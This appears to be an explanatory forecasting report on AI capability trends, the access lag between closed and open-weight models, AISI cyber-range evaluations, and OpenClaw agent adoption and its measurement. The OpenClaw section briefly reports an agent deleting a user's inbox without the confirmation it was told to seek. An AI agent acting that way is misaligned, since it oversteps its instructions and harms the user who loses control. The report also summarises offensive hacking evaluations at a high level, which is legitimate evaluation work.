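Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use one equation for every model and benchmark:

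score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks links them. Since only differences between C and D matter, the researchers fixed the scale by giving an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

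The frontier on the capability index rose by 0.55 units a year, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. If a benchmark has a slope of 2 and today's best model scores 50%, then at that rate the best score would be about 75% after one year, 90% after two and 96% after three. The yearly gains shrink even though capability on the index rises steadily, so someone who watched only the benchmark might think progress was slowing.

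The index also predicts time horizons fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles around every four months. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to doubling times of about 3.4 and 5.0 months.

A single capability score can't show how models specialise. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their scores predicted and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A more recent example is the gap Hong found on Epoch's own work between two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index. The calculation also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model does badly on them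 at first.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that nobody has shown that one unit on a capability index is the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, the way one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. The index can still rank models, and its trend may continue for a while, but whether progress has been steady or has sped up may depend on the scale used.

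### Questioning experts

Some questions have no past trend to extrapolate, such as whether a laboratory will release a model with restricted cybersecurity abilities or whether a new training method will work. Organisers of an expert panel word these questions so that the answers can later be settled without argument. "Will AI be able to hack companies?" is too vague, so a better question specifies the task, scaffold, budget, number of attempts, date and judge. For quantities, organisers usually ask for several percentiles, as Cotra gave, because a median alone doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In many panels, members answer alone, read one another's anonymised reasons and then revise, so that the most senior person doesn't determine everyone's answer.

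The way organisers combine the answers can change the forecast a lot. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 20%, 40% and 90%. The median is 20% and the average is 36%. The median ignores how extreme the last answer is, which helps if that person misread the question and hurts if they know something the others don't. Organisers can also give more weight to people with good records, if those people have answered enough similar questions for their records to be informative.

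Averaging experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. If one expert expects a horizon of 20 to 30 hours and another expects 100 to 150, averaging the endpoints gives 60 to 90 hours, which neither expects. Combining their full probability distributions preserves the disagreement, which an official may need to see.

Expert panels are most useful for estimating whether a trend will change. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* was a pilot study of one such question, what happens if AI agents speed up AI research. But experts often look at the same charts as the statisticians, so their agreement with a trend may add little independent evidence for it.

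### When AI speeds up AI research

Better models can speed up the research that produces the next models. If this feedback is strong, the doubling time will keep shrinking, and forecasts based on a rate from the years when people did nearly all the research will be too low.

METR looked for this effect using internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have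 surprised it.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the regularly updated form of the "Rosetta Stone" method. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lewis's objection applies to all these ratios.

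METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

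Anthropic's code output provides separate evidence. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated the effect on researchers' total output. In one standard economic model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Output more than doubled in every model METR tried, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Progress might still not double, because research also depends on experiments, which need scarce computing power.

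Public data can be slow to show a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the scores of Anthropic's released models could reflect a single jump with Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes a faster trend much more plausible. A government unit without access to internal results might therefore need several more releases to distinguish a single jump from a faster trend.

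### Reasons to expect a slower course

Developers may be using up a temporary source of fast progress. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for this can increase the amount tenfold without buying chips, but one that already uses 50% can at most double it before it needs more chips. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January revision, argues that this is why horizons had been growing tenfold a year, and that their growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

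Tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 3.6 months, the same rate as reported in November, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by then. But the horizon trend had not clearly sped up either, which is in some tension with a doubled rate of progress at Anthropic. This may be because a line fitted to several years of public models responds slowly to recent changes.

Work that requires judgement may also hold back research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm.

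If AI does four-fifths of research work four times as fast and leaves the remaining fifth unchanged, research overall speeds up by a factor of 2.5. If AI did that four-fifths instantly, the factor would be only five. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

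An industry's revenue growth can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Progress at the frontier of capability could speed up in the same way if a laboratory that improves faster than its rivals overtakes them. The frontier would then advance at that laboratory's pace, but it need not keep accelerating.

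### Turning the disagreement into a range

The formula can handle a changing pace if the forecaster counts the doublings in the coming year. The projections below start from a horizon of 40 hours, roughly the figure for November 2026. In the second and fourth rows, the pace changes steadily over the year.

| Assumption about the coming year | Doublings | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling time returns at once to 212 days | 1.7 | about 130 hours |
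| The pace falls to half its current rate by the end of the year | 2.5 | about 230 hours |
| The doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 3.3 | about 400 hours |
| The pace rises to twice its current rate by the end of the year | 5.0 | about 1,300 hours |

Even the slowest case gives a horizon of more than three working weeks, so a testing body can start building multi-week tasks now without settling whether progress will speed up. The larger figures are less informative because few test suites contain tasks that take a person months, and projects of that size may be easy to divide.

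An official should use the time-horizon formula when people have completed the tasks under timed conditions and the best models still fail a fair number of them. If the decision depends on one benchmark, the two-step method is better, provided the scores lie on the steep part of the curve, roughly between 10% and 90%. An index suits a large but patchy collection of scores, though the forecaster should then convert its projection back into the tasks that matter for the decision. An expert panel is best for events with no usable history and for assigning probabilities to the rows of a table like the one above.

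Two methods that use the same benchmark scores don't independently confirm each other. If a forecast based on timed tasks differs greatly from one based on experts' knowledge of laboratory plans, the official should publish the wider range and find out which assumption causes the difference before averaging the two.

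## Estimating how long capabilities take to reach the public

A forecast about the best models applies to ordinary users only after the forecaster adds the access lag. Researchers have mostly measured this lag for open-weight models, because the release dates and test scores are public.

### Looking back from an open-weight release

Researchers usually start with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and find the first closed model (one with private parameters) that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to major releases since May 2024, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to measure capability.

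The Chinese laboratory Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. For older models, Raschka found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

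A model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days by 3 December because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109. An official estimating what the public can use on an arbitrary date needs that average.

### Choices that change the result

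Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in an open model's score can change its lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 from 1 January and a new one scores 110 from 1 April. An open model released on 1 May with a score of 101 is one month behind, because the April model was the first closed model to score at least that high. With a score of 99, it would be four months behind, because the January model had already scored higher. Measurement error could easily account for the two-point difference.

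Epoch AI allows for this error with a lenient rule. It recalculates its capability index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counts an open model as caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule, open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average rose to six months. The error is large compared with the differences between models. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later.

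The choice of index and rule can determine whether there is a lag at all. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on Raschka's measure, but Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so by that rating the lag was zero.

The estimated lag also depends on the start and end dates chosen. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the model's release on 23 October, 12 days before the parameters became public. Counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64. The earlier date is right for someone who only wants to use the model online, and the later one for someone who wants to modify it or run it privately.

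A researcher can also start from a closed model and measure how long an open one takes to match it. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. On Epoch's index, o3 scored 147.3. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B came within 1.5 points of that score in July 2025, and Kimi K2.5 passed it by about one point in January 2026. The measured lag depends on whether the researcher counts from o3's announcement or its release, and on whether a near match is enough.

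| Counting from | To Qwen3-235B (slightly lower score) | To Kimi K2.5 (slightly higher score) |
|---|---|---|
| o3's announcement | 217 days | 403 days |
| o3's public release | 100 days | 286 days |

The top row is approximate because the version of o3 that OpenAI sold differed from the one it had announced. Even so, "the lag was 100 days" and "the lag was 13 months" could both be correct accounts of the same events.

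If a researcher looks forward from each closed model to the one that matches it and averages only the completed cases, the lag looks too short. The closed models that take longest to match drop out of the average. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index on 3 December and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 337, so nobody could yet say how long a match would take. Unmatched models should stay in the calculation, with lags of at least the time that has already passed.

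### The gap between internal and released models

Both Raschka and Epoch measure from the date a closed model becomes public, but laboratories have their models earlier. OpenAI released o3 117 days after announcing it, and Fable 5 went on public sale about two months after the Mythos preview. These gaps are minimum estimates of how much earlier laboratories have their models, since a company may have had a working model for some time before announcing it.

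Closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial advantage, and a model that is never released doesn't enter the public record. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of four months may understate the real gap.

The internal delay belongs in an estimate of how long the government has after a laboratory first reports a dangerous capability. But if a testing body sees a model only when it goes on sale, the delay has already passed, and including it would overstate the remaining time.

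### Comparing the published measurements

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and frontier models on hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 separate hacking tasks, then ten runs at The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network, that the model has to break into step by step. The range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

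On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's estimate of "4 to 7 months" therefore combines lags for two kinds of work, rather than giving a margin of error around one lag. The longer one applies to work that requires an agent to keep a plan going. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence, because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long operation.

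Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index for cybersecurity. The best open model on that index in October, GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Date of estimate | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index; average distance between open and closed models at equal scores since January 2023 | 3 months (calculated as 3.5, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3) |
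| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Same index; daily average from January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and ranges; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Epoch's cybersecurity index; GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 4 November 2026 | Progress Index; Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its parameters came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Same model and index, 29 days later | 93 days |

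The increase from three months to four in Epoch's figures is weak evidence that the gap widened, because Epoch changed its method between the two estimates and the interval around the first includes the second. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. The gap may have widened for general ability while narrowing for hacking, but the measurements are too rough to establish that.

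Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This figure often appears beside the open-weight figures, but it measures a different gap. Its trailing group includes closed Chinese models, which people can't download, and excludes American open-weight models, so the open-weight figures are better for estimating public access.

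All the general figures may be too low if open-weight developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones whose questions developers can't see. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, a measured lag of four months would actually be nearly eight. But private benchmarks may also overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy may score lower than the original.

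A model that is six or seven months behind can still do damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### From Claude Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest recent case of a capability reaching the public began in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares Moonshot's model with Mythos 5 on three new ranges that have stronger defences than The Last Ones.

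Doing Life simulates a small company's network with antivirus software on every machine. The agent starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step attack. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has no planted route to success. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same scaffold and a standard collection of hacking tools, without internet access. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot offered it online, with a budget of 200 million tokens per attempt.

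| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 successes in 10 attempts; average progress to step 20 of 23 | 2 successes in 10; average progress to step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 success in 10 | No success in 10; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | No success in 12 | No success in 12 |

These numbers can't show which model is better. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two successes with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The failures at Zero Energy aren't conclusive either, because a model with a 20% success rate would still fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. The results do support the conclusion that Kimi has roughly the ability that Mythos 5 had in June, even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training.

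*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. The ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so attacking a real company would probably take more attempts and cost more.

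Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so Kimi's lag was 136 days measured to its online release, or 148 days measured to when people could download it. Both figures are more than twice the 64-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi's general ability. But AISI compared Kimi with only one closed model, and an earlier one might have done equally well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on the April preview, which was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. If the preview would also have matched Kimi, the lag was closer to seven months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

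Fable 5 came out before Kimi, but its safeguards divert requests about cybersecurity, so for most people Kimi offered help that Fable 5 did not. Kimi did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and the institute did not have to modify or jailbreak it.

Frontier models already have the next such capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into the hardest range in every run they completed. If open-weight models take four to seven months from the report's date, 1 December, to catch up, they would match this result between April and July 2027. They could do so somewhat earlier, because the lag should be counted from the models' release. Martin notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027. What defenders should do in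 the meantime depends on how long their own changes take.

### Why other developers catch up

Training a model to a given level of performance becomes cheaper every year, as chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two consequences. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach that level. The performance effect is that each developer, including the biggest spenders, gets a better model for the same money. A capability can therefore spread quickly while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

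Cheaper training alone would produce longer lags than researchers have measured. If a follower has 1/R of the leader's training budget, and the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, the follower needs this many years to catch up:

lag = log R / log g

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget lags by about 25 months if costs fall threefold a year, and by about 15 months if they fall sixfold. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Followers must therefore be benefiting from the leaders' work as well as from cheaper chips and general progress in the field.

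Developers that know an approach has worked for a leader can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the training method private. DeepSeek-R1 reached a similar level 130 days later, and DeepSeek published its method for others to copy.

Followers can also train on a leader's answers, which is called distillation. This is hard to prove from outside, but it might explain some uneven results. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. But in a joint British and American test in July 2026, published by the US standards agency NIST, it did much worse at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The most capable models became able to run any code on the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

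*The Decoder's Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. If so, safeguards on a closed product also slow the spread of the capability to open models. The hypothesis fits the July results, but nobody has confirmed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later success doesn't settle the question, because AISI's new ranges didn't test exploit development.

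Lower running costs extend access to people with small budgets. In AISI's July tests, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. On separate tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50, so a user with a fixed budget could do about 45 times as many of those tasks with the cheaper model.

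### Running a model at home

People who rent an open-weight model online still depend on a hosting company, which can keep records or close an account. To avoid that, they need a model small enough for their own computer, and memory is usually the limit. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 550 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, takes up about 16 gigabytes at the same compression and fits easily.

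The lag for home users is therefore the time it takes for a small model to match an older large one. Epoch's estimate of less than a year is for a single top-end gaming card, which few households own. Solresol's estimate of 14 to 28 months may be closer for someone with an ordinary laptop, although it rests on rougher evidence. It is easier to tune a small model to a popular test than to make it broadly capable, so a small model that matches last year's best score may still be less useful than last year's best model.

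Agents make the shortage of memory worse because the computer must hold search results, files and earlier steps from a long task as well as the model's parameters. A home computer may therefore run a model well enough for conversation but not for a task of several hours. An official should test the complete agent on the stated hardware before assuming that a benchmark score will apply there.

### Extrapolating the lag

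Extending a shrinking lag in a straight line can mislead. One line fitted to the gap in June 2026 reached zero on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The projection did not account for closed developers also releasing better models, and it depended on catching up being equally easy at every distance. If followers rely partly on copying, catching up should get harder as they approach the leader, because less remains to copy.

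SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, makes the more basic objection that a benchmark covers the skills developers were trying to improve when it was created. An open model that matches an old closed model on a 2024 benchmark may still be far behind on work that became important later, such as long tasks for agents. AISI's July results fit this objection, since GLM-5.2's lag was longer on the range than on the separate tasks. A forecaster can reduce the problem by measuring the lag on both old and recent tests, and by using the longer figure when the decision concerns agents.

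Until there is better evidence of a trend, a range based on recent lags is safer than a trend line. For general ability, three to six months covers Epoch's two averages, its stricter rule and Raschka's December figure. For hacking, four to seven months is reasonable. Either range could be too short if the gap is as large as private benchmarks suggest, or if a laboratory makes another jump like the one in spring 2026. Either could be too long if a leading laboratory published a frontier model's parameters.

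Forecasters also have to convert a lag in months into a difference in ability. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a four-month lag means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as open-weight models can, and a six-month lag means about 3.2 times as long. If the best closed models can do 40-hour tasks, open-weight models would manage between 13 and 19 hours. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months and the lag stayed at four months, the ratio would rise to 4.7. Users of open-weight models would then be further behind the frontier in ability, even though their own models would be improving twice as fast.

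## Estimating how fast agents spread and what people do with them

An estimate of the access lag gives the date when people could use a capability, but not how many will. The agent program OpenClaw went from obscurity to worldwide attention in about a week, and the published figures for its use differ by a factor of almost 50.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, as a weekend project in November 2025. It is a scaffold that runs on the user's computer or a rented server. The user connects it to a language model and sends it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat service. *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files that both the user and the agent can edit. One file sets when the agent checks its connected services,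 so it can act without a new request. Add-ons called skills let it do other jobs, such as answering email or controlling the lights.

The program attracted little attention until late January 2026, when a post on the technology site Hacker News made it famous. It gained 25,000 stars in one day on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, according to O'Reilly. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of installations visible from the public internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week. Users had their agents organise calendars, monitor programming sessions and post to personal websites. One user said his agent had obtained a phone number by itself and called him in the morning.

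The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht then had an agent build Moltbook, a discussion site where agents post and people watch. Moltbook soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000 agents, 12% of the total, had posted or commented, and that activity slowly declined after the first few weeks. Many of the active agents were probably following people's instructions closely. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) classified between 9.2% and 47.9% of them as autonomous, depending on the period.

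Accidents followed almost at once. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox without doing so. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Krebs on Security (2026) also describes control panels that owners had left open to the internet, where a stranger could read months of private messages and copy the passwords the agent used. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies agent platforms, recounts an early audit of OpenClaw's skill marketplace that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857.

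OpenClaw did not need a new model. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by default, and both were already available. A testing body that re-examined capabilities only when a laboratory released a model would have had no reason to look at OpenClaw in January. Testing it once would not have been enough either, because such agents gain abilities after installation by adding skills or changing their own code, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

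How well a scaffold works still depends on the model inside it. O'Reilly compares OpenClaw's rise to that of AutoGPT, an agent program that caused similar excitement in April 2023. AutoGPT had less practical effect, perhaps because the models of its day often lost track of long tasks. If so, testers should retest old scaffolds whenever models improve, because a program that failed two years ago may now work.

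### What became of OpenClaw

Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February and said that an independent foundation would take over the project (Willison, 2026). Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes volunteers trying to turn an experiment into something companies could rely on. In July, OpenClaw announced that the foundation existed and had hired full-time staff. By then NVIDIA had launched a version with a more secure environment, and Microsoft had announced a workplace agent built on OpenClaw's code.

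OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 31 August, after almost seven weeks without a release. Earlier versions required new users to make many technical choices. The new installer checks the computer for existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and sets up what it can automatically, according to *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿. The headline describes the project, whose mascot is a lobster, as having nearly gone cold. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists further changes to memory, security and shared use. Development has continued, with another release in October, but release notes don't show whether more people use OpenClaw now than in the spring.

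### What the adoption figures counted

Reporters quoted GitHub stars more often than any other figure. A star is a bookmark, and a person can give one without installing anything. *ASTELD* compares OpenClaw with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars in April but no customers among the 500 largest American companies. LangGraph had about 30,000 stars, and 400 companies used it in their operations. A forecaster who ranked the two by stars would have misjudged which was more important to business.

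Counts of exposed installations come from scans, but they miss every copy its owner has kept private. They can also suggest opposite trends. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares a February count of 135,000, from the company SecurityScorecard, with a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March, and concludes that exposure had halved. Censys's own counts tripled between January and March. Both could be true if the number peaked in February, but when an owner closes the port that scanners look for, the agent drops out of the count while it keeps running.

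| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 360,000 (April 2026) | GitHub stars | Requires no installation or use |
| 63,070 (31 March) | Installations that Censys could see | Misses private copies; one person may run several |
| About 500,000 (late March) | Internet-facing installations, in *ASTELD* | Rests on a press interview; eight times the Censys count |
| 3 million (April) | Monthly active users, in *ASTELD* | Comes from websites that compile statistics |
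| 1.5 million (early February) | Agents registered on Moltbook | 17,000 owners, according to Wiz |
| 4.5 million a week (July) | "New claws", according to OpenClaw | No definition of a claw |

The last figure amounts to more than 19 million new claws a month, over six times the monthly users claimed in April, so it can't be a count of lasting users. Some installations also happened without the computer owner's consent. Krebs on Security describes an attack in which a compromised update to the coding assistant Cline put OpenClaw on thousands of computers.

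### Better data and their errors

A count of active users is the most direct measure, provided the publisher defines "active". A person who opens an app once a month counts the same as one who runs an agent all day, and someone with two accounts counts twice. Many users of a chat product also never turn on its agent functions. Open-source programs often have no central accounts, so forecasters count downloads instead.

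Download counts usually overstate the number of people using a package. The package registry npm counts every time it successfully delivers a package file, including to automated build servers, copying services and research bots. npm's 2014 explanation, *numeric precision matters*, notes that the count omits repeat installations from a copy saved on the user's computer, and advises treating the totals as a rough guide to popularity. Attackers now exploit the automated traffic. According to ReversingLabs' account of Tenable's *Download pumping* research, attackers published more than 700 versions of one malicious package, and bots downloaded it roughly 50,000 times in three days although it had no real users.

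Paid tokens are harder to inflate because somebody has to buy them. But they measure how much work agents do, and a few heavy users can account for most of it. Steinberger said in October that he had spent $10 million on tokens in a month, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator says he spent $10M in tokens last month* (2026), which relays a report in The Register. Half a million people with $20 subscriptions would spend the same amount. Token counts also rise when agents take more steps to do the same job, and when prices fall, spending can understate growth in use.

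Token data may also come from an unusual group of customers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In August, eight of its ten most-used models by tokens had open weights. People who use OpenRouter want to choose among models, so they are probably more willing than most to try open ones. The figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly or run a model at home.

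AI laboratories can see what their users ask for. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* found that around 70% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work and about 4% concerned programming. The study excluded business accounts and developers who connect their own software to the models, so these shares don't describe AI use in general. Each laboratory sees only its own customers, usually relies on a model to sort the conversations, rarely learns whether the user used the answer, and decides what to publish.

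Researchers can use surveys to cover several companies' products and ask people why they stopped using one. But respondents misremember how much they use AI and disagree about what counts as an agent. A survey of professional developers also can't represent the public.

Users' own accounts give detail that the counts lack. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from between January and April. They used a language model to find and label 73,093 first-hand experiences. Each label recorded something the writer cared about, such as cost or control, and whether the agent had satisfied it. The agent had done so in 67.7% of posts about how well a task went, 34.7% of posts about the money and effort involved, and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. These percentages don't measure how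 often OpenClaw fails, because people mostly write about risk when something has alarmed them, and one person can post many times. But they suggest that a forecaster who asks only whether agents finish their tasks will miss many of the reasons people stop using agents.

### The typical user and the most capable user

An average can hide very different kinds of use, including some that are changing quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over three months, while the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length, to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

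Misuse forecasts depend on that far end, because one person can cause the harm. Krebs on Security reports Amazon's account of a single Russian-speaking attacker, or perhaps a small group, who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. A survey of typical users would not have found this attacker. Amazon judged the attacker's own technical skills to be limited, and the attacker moved on to easier targets when one was well defended. "Most capable" therefore has to mean capable with AI's help, which may include people who have little training but are patient with the tools and have many weak targets.

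Economic forecasts depend on the total time agents save across all users. Suppose 1,000 enthusiasts each save 40 hours a week with agents, and a million ordinary users each save half an hour. The enthusiasts save 40,000 hours in total and the ordinary users save 500,000. Doubling each ordinary user's saving to an hour would therefore benefit the economy far more than doubling the number of enthusiasts. To forecast ordinary users' savings, an official needs to know how often typical users return to their agents and how much checking the agents' work requires.

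### The argument that diffusion is slow

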